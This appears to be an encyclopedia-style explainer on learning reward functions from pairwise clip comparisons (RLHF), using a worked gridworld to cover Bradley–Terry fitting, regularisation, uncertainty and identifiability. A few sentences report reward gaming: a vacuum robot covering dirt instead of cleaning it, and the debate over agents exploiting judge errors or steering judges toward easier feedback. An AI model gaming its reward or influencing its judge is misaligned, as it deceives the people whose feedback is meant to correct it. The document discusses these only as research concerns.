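# Learning reward functions from pairwise comparisons of short behaviour clips

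## What problem does an agent solve when it learns from compared clips?

Learning a reward function from pairwise comparisons is a method in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest total. When learning from comparisons, the agent is not given these numbers. A judge, usually a person, watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The agent estimates a reward function from many such choices and acts to maximise the total estimated reward.

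Researchers call this field preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that the literature often uses the two names interchangeably, but treats RLHF as the broader term because it also covers numerical scores, corrections and comments in plain language.

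### States, actions and a hidden reward

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It depends only on $s$ and $a$, not on earlier steps. A reward function $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to each step. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in that run. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns to every state either one action or a probability for each action.

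The return of a trajectory $\tau$ with $H$ steps is the total reward along it,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \, r(s_h, a_h),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A policy $\pi$ has an expected return $J(\pi)$, the average of $R(\tau)$ over the chance in the transitions and in the policy's own choices. The best policy, $\pi^*$, is the one with the highest $J$.

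A small map makes these terms concrete.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | road | road | road | road |
| Bottom row | start (road) | mud | mud | goal |

The agent begins in the bottom left cell and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of −1 for entering a road cell, −4 for mud and +10 for the goal, where the episode ends. Every move succeeds, so each transition probability is 0 or 1. (On slippery ground, a move to the right might succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the agent where it was.) Rewards are not discounted, so $\gamma = 1$.

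The road route goes up, three cells to the right and down into the goal, for a return of −4 + 10 = 6. The mud route runs along the bottom row and earns −8 + 10 = 2. An agent can also cut the corner by going up, two cells to the right, down into the second mud cell and across into the goal, which earns −3 − 4 + 10 = 3.

The rewards are now hidden from the agent, which still sees which cells are road, mud and goal. Instead of the rewards, it has a judge who can compare segments, which are stretches of consecutive steps from a trajectory. A segment that a person watches is called a clip. A segment's summed reward is the total of the hidden rewards over its steps. Clip A starts in the top left cell and follows the road three cells to the right, for a summed reward of −3. Clip B starts in the same cell, goes two cells right along the road and then down into the mud, for −1 − 1 − 4 = −6. Both clips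 stop one move short of the goal. A judge who goes by summed reward and makes no mistakes prefers A.

Real judges make mistakes, so *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) formalises the problem by giving each pair of trajectories a probability that the expert will prefer one to the other. The agent observes only a sample of her answers.

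### Why ask for comparisons?

A designer could write the reward function by hand for a map of eight cells, but for other tasks the numbers are hard to choose. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites work on cancer treatment in which the researchers gave a patient's death a reward of −60, with little justification. Its other example is football, where a corner is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but nobody can say by how much. Wirth and colleagues point out that an event to be avoided no matter what would need an infinitely negative reward, which breaks the usual algorithms, so the designer has to choose a finite number.

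The choice of numbers matters because small changes can sharply alter behaviour. On the map, if the designer set mud at −1.5 instead of −4, the agent would go straight through it, because that route would total 10 − 3 = 7, while the route around it totals 6. A written reward can also have loopholes. Wirth and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, so it may cover the dirt up.

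Someone could instead demonstrate the task and let the agent infer a reward that explains the demonstration, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. That requires a person who can do the task. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) considers swarms of small robots. A person can hardly take the place of one robot in a swarm, and usually does not know what that robot should do for the swarm to succeed. In the paper's method, the expert only has to say which of two behaviours is closer to what she wants. The robot performs both, so it can do whichever she chooses. Kaufmann and colleagues add that agents trained on demonstrations struggle to do better than the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

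The judge could also score behaviour directly. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, this takes steady effort, delays learning while the agent waits for a score, and produces scores that people struggle to keep consistent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some tasks and just as useful for learning what they preferred.

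Each comparison carries little information, because a choice between two clips has only two possible answers, while a mark out of ten has ten. Wirth and colleagues accept that ratings contain more information in principle, but think it unclear whether an expert can convey the extra detail reliably. Comparisons also do not remove every way for an agent to game its reward. Kaufmann and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether agents may learn to exploit the judge's errors, or even to influence the judge towards feedback that is easier to satisfy.

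### The feedback loop

The method runs as a cycle.

1. The agent acts. It follows its current policy for some episodes and stores the trajectories. At the outset the policy is usually random.
2. It cuts clips from the stored trajectories and pairs them up. For the video games and simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues, a clip lasted one to two seconds.
3. It puts a query to the judge: which of these two clips is better? Some systems also accept "equally good" or "cannot compare".
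4. It fits a reward function to all the answers so far, looking for the one that makes those answers most probable. Most methods rely here on the Bradley–Terry rule, which makes the chance of preferring a clip a logistic function of the difference in summed reward.
5. It plans or trains on the estimated reward. On a small map the agent can compute the best route exactly; on a large task it runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with the estimate standing in for the true reward.
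6. It returns to the first step with the new policy.

Suppose the agent on the map starts by guessing that every step has a reward of −1 and the goal has a reward of 10. It expects a total of 8 from the mud route and 6 from the road, so it takes the mud route. It then gets clips A and B from some exploratory runs and asks the judge to compare them. The judge picks A. The clips share their first two steps and differ only in the last, so the agent learns that entering mud is worse than entering road. It doesn't learn how much worse, and its choice of route depends on that. If it keeps the road and goal rewards fixed and lowers the mud reward to −1.5, it will still take the mud route. It switches to the road only when its estimate of the mud reward falls below −2.

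Wirth and colleagues distinguish fitting a reward function from two other ways to use the answers: adjusting the policy directly, and learning to predict which of two behaviours the expert would prefer without giving either a number. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, fitting a reward function has practical advantages: standard supervised learning can do the fitting, researchers can examine the estimated reward on its own, and the agent can practise on episodes that no judge has seen. For example, an estimated reward for mud applies to every muddy cell, including those that never appeared in a clip.

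Collecting comparisons repeatedly matters because a new policy leads the agent into situations that earlier comparisons didn't cover. If all the queries come at the start, the agent may later find behaviour that gets a high estimated reward but that the judge would reject. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting such errors in the estimate. Repeated collection also makes the policy harder to train, since the reward changes with every refit.

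### Regret and query efficiency

Policy regret measures how much a policy loses against the best one, in true reward:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi).$$

On the map the best return is 6, which gives the following values.

| Route | Steps before the goal | Return | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4 road | 6 | 0 |
| Cut corner | 3 road, 1 mud | 3 | 3 |
| Straight through the mud | 2 mud | 2 | 4 |

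A policy that takes the road route or the mud route with equal probability has an expected return of 4 and so a regret of 2.

Cumulative regret adds up these losses over the episodes of learning. An agent that wades twice, cuts the corner once and then keeps to the road has a cumulative regret of 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 after three episodes, and it is still 11 after a hundred. An agent that never learns and wades every time reaches 400 by then. Researchers look for a total that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, because the average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. Some algorithms run two policies in every round to compare the results. *OPRIDE* (2026), a paper on preference-based learning from recorded data, averages the two losses, so a round with one road run and one mud run adds (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

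The agent cannot compute its own regret because it lacks the true reward function. Researchers can compute it if they use a simulated judge, a program that answers the queries from a reward function they wrote, because they then know the true return of every policy. When no written reward function exists, Christiano and colleagues ask people how well the finished behaviour meets a goal stated in words.

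Achieving low regret is a different goal from estimating the reward accurately. An estimate of −3 for mud is wrong, but the agent still takes the road and has no regret. An estimate of −1.5 correctly predicts the judge's choice between clips A and B, but leads to a regret of 4 in every episode. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) aim for a competent policy and treat a good model of the expert's preferences only as a means to it.

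Query efficiency is how few queries a learner needs to reach a given policy regret. If one learner settles on the road after 6 answers and another after 30, both end at zero regret, and the first is five times as efficient at that target. Each query takes up a person's time, so *UBP2* (2026), a planning method for preference-based learning, assumes a limited number of them. An early measurement comes from the maze experiment in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, where a simulated judge favoured whichever run came closer to the target or reached it sooner. The robot reached the target after showing the judge 39 policies on average. A version that relied only on the judge's verdicts, with no learned estimate to filter out poor candidates, needed 140.

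Saving queries can conflict with avoiding regret. An agent may have to walk into the mud on purpose to obtain a clip worth asking about, which adds to its regret. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) counts regret and queries separately, and in its analysis a smaller regret requires more queries.

### Origins

Earlier systems had people score an agent's actions as it acted. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, learning from preferences began in 2011 with two independent papers. Akrour and colleagues had an expert rank whole demonstrations by a robot, while *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, ranked the actions available to the agent in a given state. In 2012 Fürnkranz and colleagues provided a formal framework for preferences over trajectories, and *APRIL* added a way to choose which behaviour to show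 the expert next. The same year, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson and colleagues, asked for comparisons of short runs from the same state. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep learning by using neural networks for both the policy and the reward, which made it usable on tasks too complex for hand-made descriptions of behaviour. From 2019 researchers applied the idea to language models, with a judge comparing two pieces of text instead of two clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces this work through text summarisation and InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, to ChatGPT. Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

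## How do comparisons become a reward function?

To work back from answers to rewards, the agent needs an assumption about how rewards produce answers. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if segment A has summed reward $R_A$ and segment B has summed reward $R_B$, the chance that the judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

Clips A and B on the map have total rewards of −3 and −6. The gap is 3, so a judge who follows the rule picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds that the judge picks a clip by $e$, about 2.72, so a gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

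The sum contains no discount factor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* notes that this amounts to assuming that the judge does not care when in the clip something happens. Some versions, such as *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), add a temperature, which sets how steeply the chance that a clip is preferred rises with the gap between its summed reward and the other clip's.

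### Roots in choice theory

Ernst Zermelo first published this rule in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). In its original form, every item has a positive strength $\pi$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. Setting $\pi = e^{R}$ gives the formula above.

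Several different assumptions about choice lead to the same rule. In 1955 I. J. Good started from the idea that odds should multiply, so a judge who prefers A to B at 20 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1 should prefer A to C at 60 to 1. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the rule from the axiom that the relative chance of choosing one option over another stays the same whatever else is on offer.

Another derivation starts with L. L. Thurstone's 1927 proposal that each option makes an impression equal to its true value plus a random error, and that the judge picks the option with the stronger impression. On the map, she picks clip B when the errors favour it by more than 3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of picking A is a slightly different S-shaped function of the gap, called the probit. If they follow the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values,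 the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry rule. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

All these versions place every option on a single scale, so they cannot represent some judges' preferences. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give rock-paper-scissors as an example of preferences that no set of scores can reproduce.

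The classical model can give a chess player her own rating because she plays many games. A judge may see a given clip only once, so the agent instead computes each clip's score from a reward function that all clips share. If clip A or B involves mud, the judge's answer about them also changes the predicted answer for every other pair that involves mud.

### From answers to a loss

To find the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable, the agent stores two numbers for each comparison, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. They are 1 and 0 if the judge picked A, and 0 and 1 if she picked B. Assuming that each answer depends only on the two clips shown, the probability of all the answers together (the likelihood) is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum:

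$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \Big[\mu_A \ln \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln \hat P(B \succ A)\Big].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward function and $\hat P$ is the chance computed from it with the Bradley–Terry rule. The formula is the cross-entropy loss used in machine learning. It adds a larger loss for answers that the estimate made less likely. If the estimated reward is 3 higher for A than for B, an answer for A adds $-\ln 0.953 \approx 0.05$ to the loss, while an answer for B adds 3.05.

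The same loss trains a classifier that predicts which of two clips will be preferred. In the open-source software imitation, as described in *Preference Comparisons*, the classifier's raw output is the difference between the two clips' returns, which the logistic function then turns into a probability. The agent trains the classifier to obtain the rewards that make up those returns.

Christiano and colleagues record a tie as $\mu_A = \mu_B = 1/2$, which counts as half a preference for each clip. If the clips' estimated total rewards differ by 3, a tie adds 1.55 to the loss. If the totals are equal, it adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the minimum, so ties pull the two totals together. This is a workaround, because the Bradley–Terry rule gives ties no probability. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) mentions extensions by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson that give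 ties a probability.

Christiano and colleagues leave a comparison out of the data when the judge answers "cannot compare". They told judges to give this answer when they could not follow a clip, for example when a pendulum had swung off the side of the screen. Unlike a tie, which is evidence that two clips are about equally good, this answer gives no evidence about how the clips compare.

### Fitting the cost of mud by hand

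Suppose the agent knows that a road step has a reward of −1 and wants to estimate the reward for mud, $m$. Clip A totals −3 and clip B totals $-2 + m$, so the gap is $\Delta = -1 - m$. The judge compares the two clips 20 times and picks A in 19 of them. The loss is

$$-19 \ln \hat P - \ln(1 - \hat P), \qquad \hat P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

It is smallest when the predicted share of answers for A equals the observed share, $\hat P = 19/20$. The odds are then 19 to 1, so $\Delta = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$ and $m \approx -3.94$, close to the true value of −4. Other results give other estimates:

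| Answers for A | Fitted gap | Fitted mud reward | Route the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.85 | −1.85 | mud |
| 15 of 20 | 1.10 | −2.10 | road |
| 18 of 20 | 2.20 | −3.20 | road |
| 19 of 20 | 2.94 | −3.94 | road |
| 20 of 20 | no finite value | no finite value | road |

The size of the gap comes entirely from how often the judge goes against her usual choice. A judge who never erred would pick A every time, whether the reward for mud were −1.5 or −40.

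The last row of the table shows the fit for such a judge. With 20 answers out of 20, the loss is $20\ln(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. Each lower value of $m$ fits better than the one before, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. L. R. Ford found the general condition for avoiding this in 1957. As Fang and colleagues state it, a unique finite best fit exists only if, however one splits the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. With only these two clips, this means B must win at least once.

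The usual fix is regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme values to the loss. Suppose the designer adds $(m+1)^2/18$, which pulls the mud reward $m$ towards the road reward. If all 20 answers favour A, the best fit is $m = -4.83$. A stronger penalty, $(m+1)^2/2$, gives $m = -3.13$. When the answers are unanimous, the estimate therefore depends heavily on the designer's choice of penalty.

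The penalty is equivalent to a prior, the probability distribution the agent starts with before it sees any answers. A penalty of $(m+1)^2/18$ corresponds to a normal distribution centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 3. To set the strength of their penalty, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the answers and adjusted the penalty until the loss on those answers was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. They also assumed that each answer had a fixed chance of being random.

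### Dividing one answer among the steps

The judge compares whole clips, but the agent needs a reward for each step. The Bradley–Terry rule spreads each answer equally over the steps in a clip. Fitting programs usually lower the loss in small adjustments. When the judge prefers A, an adjustment of size $\eta$ raises the estimated reward of every step in A by $\eta(1-\hat P)$ and lowers that of every step in B by the same amount, where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers A.

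Suppose road and mud both start at −1 and $\eta = 1$. The estimated totals are equal, so $\hat P$ is 0.5 and each step counts for 0.5. Road occurs three times in A and twice in B, so its reward rises by 0.5 overall, to −0.5. Mud occurs once, in B, and falls to −1.5. The shared road steps cancel, which leaves only the contrast between one road step and one mud step. (Clips of equal length can reveal only differences of this kind, which is why the calculation by hand had to assume the road reward.)

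Cancellation cannot separate the rewards of terrains that always occur together. Add gravel to the map, with reward $g$, and suppose that every clip with a mud step also has one gravel step. The judge compares three road steps with a clip of one road, one gravel and one mud step, and picks the road clip 19 times out of 20. The fitted gap is again 2.94, which gives $g + m = -4.94$. Gravel at −1 and mud at −3.94 fit the answers, but so do gravel at −3.94 and mud at −1. More answers about the same pair would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but would not show how to divide it between the two terrains. A penalty of equal strength on both rewards would divide it evenly, with no evidence for doing so. The division matters for planning, because an agent that puts mud at −1 will cross any mud it finds without gravel.

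A clip with gravel and no mud separates the effect of gravel from that of mud. If the judge is equally likely to prefer a clip of three road steps or a clip of two road steps and one gravel step, gravel must have the same reward as road. Mud then accounts for the rest of the penalty, at −3.94.

In general, the agent can write each comparison as a row in a table, listing how many more steps of each terrain one clip has than the other. Once the road reward is known, the answers can determine the other terrains' rewards only if none of their columns is a weighted sum of the others. In the gravel example, the columns for gravel and mud were identical before the extra clip was added. Fang and colleagues describe a similar condition for Bradley–Terry models with measured features, which in effect requires the features to vary enough from one comparison to the next.

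Large tasks have no short list of terrains whose rewards can be checked. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that many reward functions give the preferred clip the higher total reward, and that with too few comparisons the choice among them is arbitrary. An estimate may give the right totals for the clips in the data but the wrong rewards for the steps within them, and it then fails on new behaviour. *PAWS* (2026) identifies a related mismatch in which the estimate is trained on whole clips but the agent uses it one step at a time.

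Shorter clips make it easier to assign credit because each comparison covers fewer steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compared whole trajectories instead, and suggests that the difficulty of assigning credit may have caused the noise in its results.

Other methods add information about which steps matter. Verma and Metcalf train a second model to predict what happens next in a clip, and measure how much weight it places on each earlier step. They then divide the clip's estimated total reward among the steps in proportion to those weights, and train the step rewards towards these targets. If the weights for clip B were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and its estimated total were −6, the targets would be −1.2, −1.2 and −3.6. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method reached a success rate of at least 80% with as little as half the feedback that earlier methods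 needed. It assumes that the steps useful for prediction are also the steps that judges attend to, which may not be true for every task. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines comparisons with expert demonstrations, and replaces the plain sum of step rewards with a weighted one.

### Linear models, Gaussian processes and neural networks

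The loss works with any kind of reward function, so the designer has to choose one. The simplest is a weighted sum of features,

$$\hat r(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(s,a),$$

where a person picks the features $\phi$ and the agent learns the weights $w$. On the map, one feature could be 1 for a road step and 0 otherwise, and another could do the same for mud. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression, whose loss has no false minima to trap the search. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) fits a linear reward of this kind to medical records. Its comparisons come from outcomes, with the trajectories of stable patients ranked above those of patients who went into shock.

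A linear model can express only what its features allow. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a robot that played a form of mini-golf. The robot controlled the speed and angle of its shot, and each person privately assigned scores to eight targets. A reward linear in speed and angle can favour harder or softer shots, and shots further left or right, but its maximum always lies at an extreme, so it can never favour a target in the middle.

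Bıyık and colleagues instead modelled the reward with a Gaussian process. They did not assume a formula for the reward, only that behaviours with similar features have similar rewards. A function called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity decreases as the features become more different. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so the researchers set the reward of one arbitrary behaviour to zero.

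Ten people took part, and each model learned from 15 answers per person. The Gaussian process predicted 74% of further answers correctly, compared with 62% for the linear model. On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated the Gaussian process's final shot 6.9 on average and the linear model's 3.4. Both models selected their own questions. A Gaussian process trained on random questions also predicted only 62% correctly, so flexibility alone did not improve the predictions. The task was also designed to suit the Gaussian process. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process caught up.

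Gaussian processes become slow to compute when there are many features, so a person still has to choose a few good ones. The mini-golf model also assigns one reward to each whole trajectory. This avoids dividing credit among steps, but gives an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm no step rewards to use.

Neural networks don't need hand-made features. For video games, Christiano and colleagues used a network that took four consecutive screen images, passed them through four layers of image filters, and output the reward as one number. For simulated robots they used a small network with two layers of 64 units. This flexibility requires more data, and they collected 700 human answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. A network with thousands of adjustable numbers can also fit the quirks of its training answers, which makes regularisation more important. Christiano and colleagues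 acknowledge that a simpler model would have been enough for the robot tasks, whose true rewards were quadratic functions of the features. They chose networks so that the same method would work where the reward had no such simple form.

### How sure is the estimate?

A single best-fit estimate does not indicate how uncertain it is. The estimate for mud is −3.94 whether 19 of 20 answers favour clip A or 190 of 200 do, although the estimate from the larger sample is much more reliable.

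A Bayesian agent keeps a probability for every candidate reward function. It starts from a prior, and after each answer it multiplies the probability of each candidate by the chance which that candidate gave to the answer. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The outcome is the posterior:

$$p(r \mid \text{answers}) \propto p(r) \prod_{\text{answers}} P(\text{answer} \mid r).$$

Suppose the agent considers three possible rewards for mud and begins with equal belief in each.

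| Mud reward | Gap between A and B | Chance of picking A | Prior | After one answer for A | After 19 of 20 for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.260 | 0.002 |
| −2.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.333 | 0.342 | 0.174 |
| −4 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.333 | 0.398 | 0.824 |

For the first answer, the agent multiplies each candidate's prior by the chance of picking A under that candidate. The products are 0.207, 0.273 and 0.318, which add up to 0.798. Dividing each product by that total gives the fifth column. This answer changes the probabilities only a little, because A was the likely choice under all three candidates.

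The posterior also affects the choice of route, because wading is best only if mud's reward is −1.5. The probability the agent assigns to that value falls from 33% to 26% after one answer, and to 0.2% after twenty. If the second answer had favoured clip B, the probability would have risen to 55%, because that answer had less than a 5% chance if the reward was −4.

With a continuous range of candidates, the posterior usually has no simple formula. Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution centred on its peak. The more sharply the loss curves there, the narrower the distribution. Applied to the mud estimate with a flat prior, the approximation gives a standard deviation of about 1.03 after 20 answers and 0.32 after 200. A regularised fit would give the same peak, and the Bayesian calculation adds the width.

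Even this approximation takes a lot of computation for neural networks, so many researchers instead use an ensemble, which is several networks fitted separately to the same task. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, each on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement so that some answers appeared several times and others not at all. The researchers rescaled the networks' outputs to a common range and averaged them to get the reward. Where the networks disagree, the agent treats the reward as uncertain.

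With the 20 answers about mud, the ensemble members disagree because their estimates depend on how often the single answer for B appears in each resample. A resample that contains it once gives −3.94, and one that contains it twice gives −3.20. About 36% of resamples omit it, and without regularisation their estimates diverge to minus infinity. But an ensemble is only a rough substitute for a posterior, since networks trained on overlapping data can agree on the same mistake.

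Disagreement about which clip will win can also mix two kinds of uncertainty. The agent may have too few answers to estimate the reward well, or it may have a good estimate but be unable to predict the judge's random errors. After 200 answers, the estimate for mud is quite precise, but the judge will still pick clip B about one time in 20. *UBP2* therefore measures the uncertainty of its reward ensemble with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which separates uncertainty about the model from random noise.

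## What can comparisons never reveal about the reward?

Many gaps in the agent's knowledge close as the judge answers more queries, but some would remain even after unlimited queries. We can find these by assuming that judges follow summed reward and compare every possible pair of clips of a given length infinitely often. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a model of the judge identifiable if, under these conditions, every best-fitting reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. This must hold for every task and clip length, so a single counterexample shows that a model is not identifiable.

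The definition does not require the exact reward, so an estimate of −3 for mud is still good enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition. The answers suffice for a purpose if any two reward functions that produce the same answers also give the same result for that purpose.

### Adding a constant to every step

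Adding 2 to every reward on the map changes the agent's best behaviour, but the judge still picks clip A over clip B about 95% of the time. Clip A now totals 3 and clip B totals 0, so the gap is still 3. The same happens with any two clips of equal length, because adding a constant $c$ to every step raises the total of each $n$-step clip by $cn$, which cancels when one total is subtracted from the other.

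| Constant added | Road | Mud | Goal | Gap between A and B | Road route | Mud route | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4 | −7 | 7 | 3 | −9 | −7 | go through the mud |
| 0 | −1 | −4 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 2 | take the road |
| +2 | 1 | −2 | 12 | 3 | 16 | 8 | never reach the goal |

In the last row each road step earns 1, so an undiscounted agent can collect more by walking back and forth along the road than by taking any route to the goal. The road route remains best only for constants between −2 and 1.

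The constant $c$ matters here because episodes end at the goal, so their lengths differ. It adds $cT$ to the return of a trajectory of $T$ steps, which favours long trajectories if $c$ is positive and short ones if it is negative. If all episodes have the same length, every return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Knox and colleagues saw the effect in answers from people who compared three-step clips of a delivery agent on a grid. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 matches random moves. They first fitted summed reward to more than 1,400 answers, none of which involved clips where the episode ended before the last step, and the policy scored −12.7. When the data included such clips, about 180 answers were enough for a near-optimal policy. More answers about the original kind of clip would therefore not have supplied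 the missing information.

### Ways to fix the constant

One remedy is to make all episodes equally long. Suppose every episode on the map lasts ten steps, and an agent that reaches the goal idles there at a reward of 0. The road route still totals 6, while ten steps of pacing along the road total −10. Adding 2 to every step, including the idle ones, raises these totals to 26 and 10, so the road route still has the higher total. Christiano and colleagues used fixed-length episodes, and the documentation of the imitation library warns against tasks whose episodes vary in length. It also notes that fixed lengths usually slow training, because the agent spends more time in situations where its actions no longer matter. The judge must also see some idle steps, or the answers will contain no evidence about how idling compares with walking.

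Knox and colleagues instead set the reward after the end of an episode to 0 and showed judges clips in which the episode ended before the clip did. In clip C, the agent steps down from the top right cell of the map into the goal and then idles for two steps, for a total reward of 10. In clip D, it starts two cells further back and reaches the goal on its third step, for a total of 8. A judge prefers C about 88% of the time. If the agent added 2 to every reward except the idle one, C would total 12 and D 14, and the predicted share for C would fall to 12%, so the judges' answers can now rule out the shift.

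The designer assumes the zero, and the judge may not share that assumption. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can start other rewarding work once it finishes. Suppose the judge therefore values each step after the goal at 3. The agent holds that value at 0, so it fits every other reward 3 too low and takes the mud route, as in the top row of the table. That choice is right if the next job counts too, but not otherwise. Knox (2024) claims only that the method reduces the problem.

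Other systems fix the constant implicitly, by normalising the estimated rewards or penalising large values. Knox and colleagues object that papers using these methods do not discuss the assumption this makes about what the judge wants. This assumption can be bad. If the agent sets the average reward over the six steps of clips A and B to 0, road gets +0.5 and mud gets −2.5, and the agent again has no reason to finish.

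### Order without size

Comparisons cannot reveal a constant shift in the reward, even when judges make mistakes. They fail in two further ways when judges make no mistakes and always choose the clip with the higher summed reward.

Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between a safe action, which earns 0, and a gamble, which earns $r_{\text{win}}$ or −10 with equal probability. Each clip shows only one outcome, so the judge ranks a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss for any positive $r_{\text{win}}$. These rankings are the same whether $r_{\text{win}}$ is 11 or 9, but the gamble earns 0.5 on average in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so the rankings cannot reveal which action is better.

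Their other example is deterministic. An agent can leave a corridor at once for a reward of −10, or walk out in two steps that have equal rewards. If each step gives −4, walking totals −8 and is better. If each gives −6, walking totals −12 and the agent should leave at once. A judge of one-step clips prefers a walking step to the immediate exit in both cases. Two-step clips would distinguish these cases, but they fail for a corridor of three steps. There the agent should walk if each step gives −3 and leave at once if each gives −4, yet the order of all the two-step clips is the same. For any fixed clip length, Knox and colleagues construct a corridor one step longer than the clip that has the same problem.

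A judge's mistakes help because their frequency depends on the size of the gap between the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a judge prefers the win to the safe result at odds of about 8,100 to 1 if $r_{\text{win}}$ is 9, and about 60,000 to 1 if it is 11. Unlimited answers would reveal which value is right, but no real judge could supply enough. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the judge would prefer the win 71% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second, and a thousand or so answers could be enough to distinguish them.

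Skalse and colleagues stress that information about the size of reward differences comes from the exact form of the Bradley–Terry noise and is absent from many other kinds of noise. A judge who gets 5% of her answers wrong regardless of the clips would pick clip A over clip B 95% of the time, whether the reward for mud were −1.5 or −40. An agent that assumed Bradley–Terry noise would infer a reward gap of about 2.9 in both cases.

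Knox and colleagues also tested gambles in simulation, on small grids where some cells gave rewards at random and a safe exit gave a reward of 50. They fitted summed reward to 3,000 comparisons in each grid.

| Gamble (equal chances) | Near-optimal, error-free judge | Near-optimal, noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | 10 of 10 grids | 10 of 10 grids |
| 100 or −1 | 10 of 10 grids | 10 of 10 grids |
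| 1,000 or −50 | 0 of 10 grids | 0 of 10 grids |
| 100 or −1,000 | 0 of 10 grids | 10 of 10 grids |

Noise in the judge's answers made learning possible in only one of the two hard cases. A Bradley–Terry judge almost never errs when outcomes are hundreds of points apart, so 3,000 answers contain very little information about the size of such gaps.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for language models. If the data record only which of two replies is better, no algorithm can always select the best model from a given set. One model may win on more prompts while another avoids false statements on a critical medical prompt, and counting wins does not show how much that prompt matters. The paper proposes collecting feedback on how much better one reply is.

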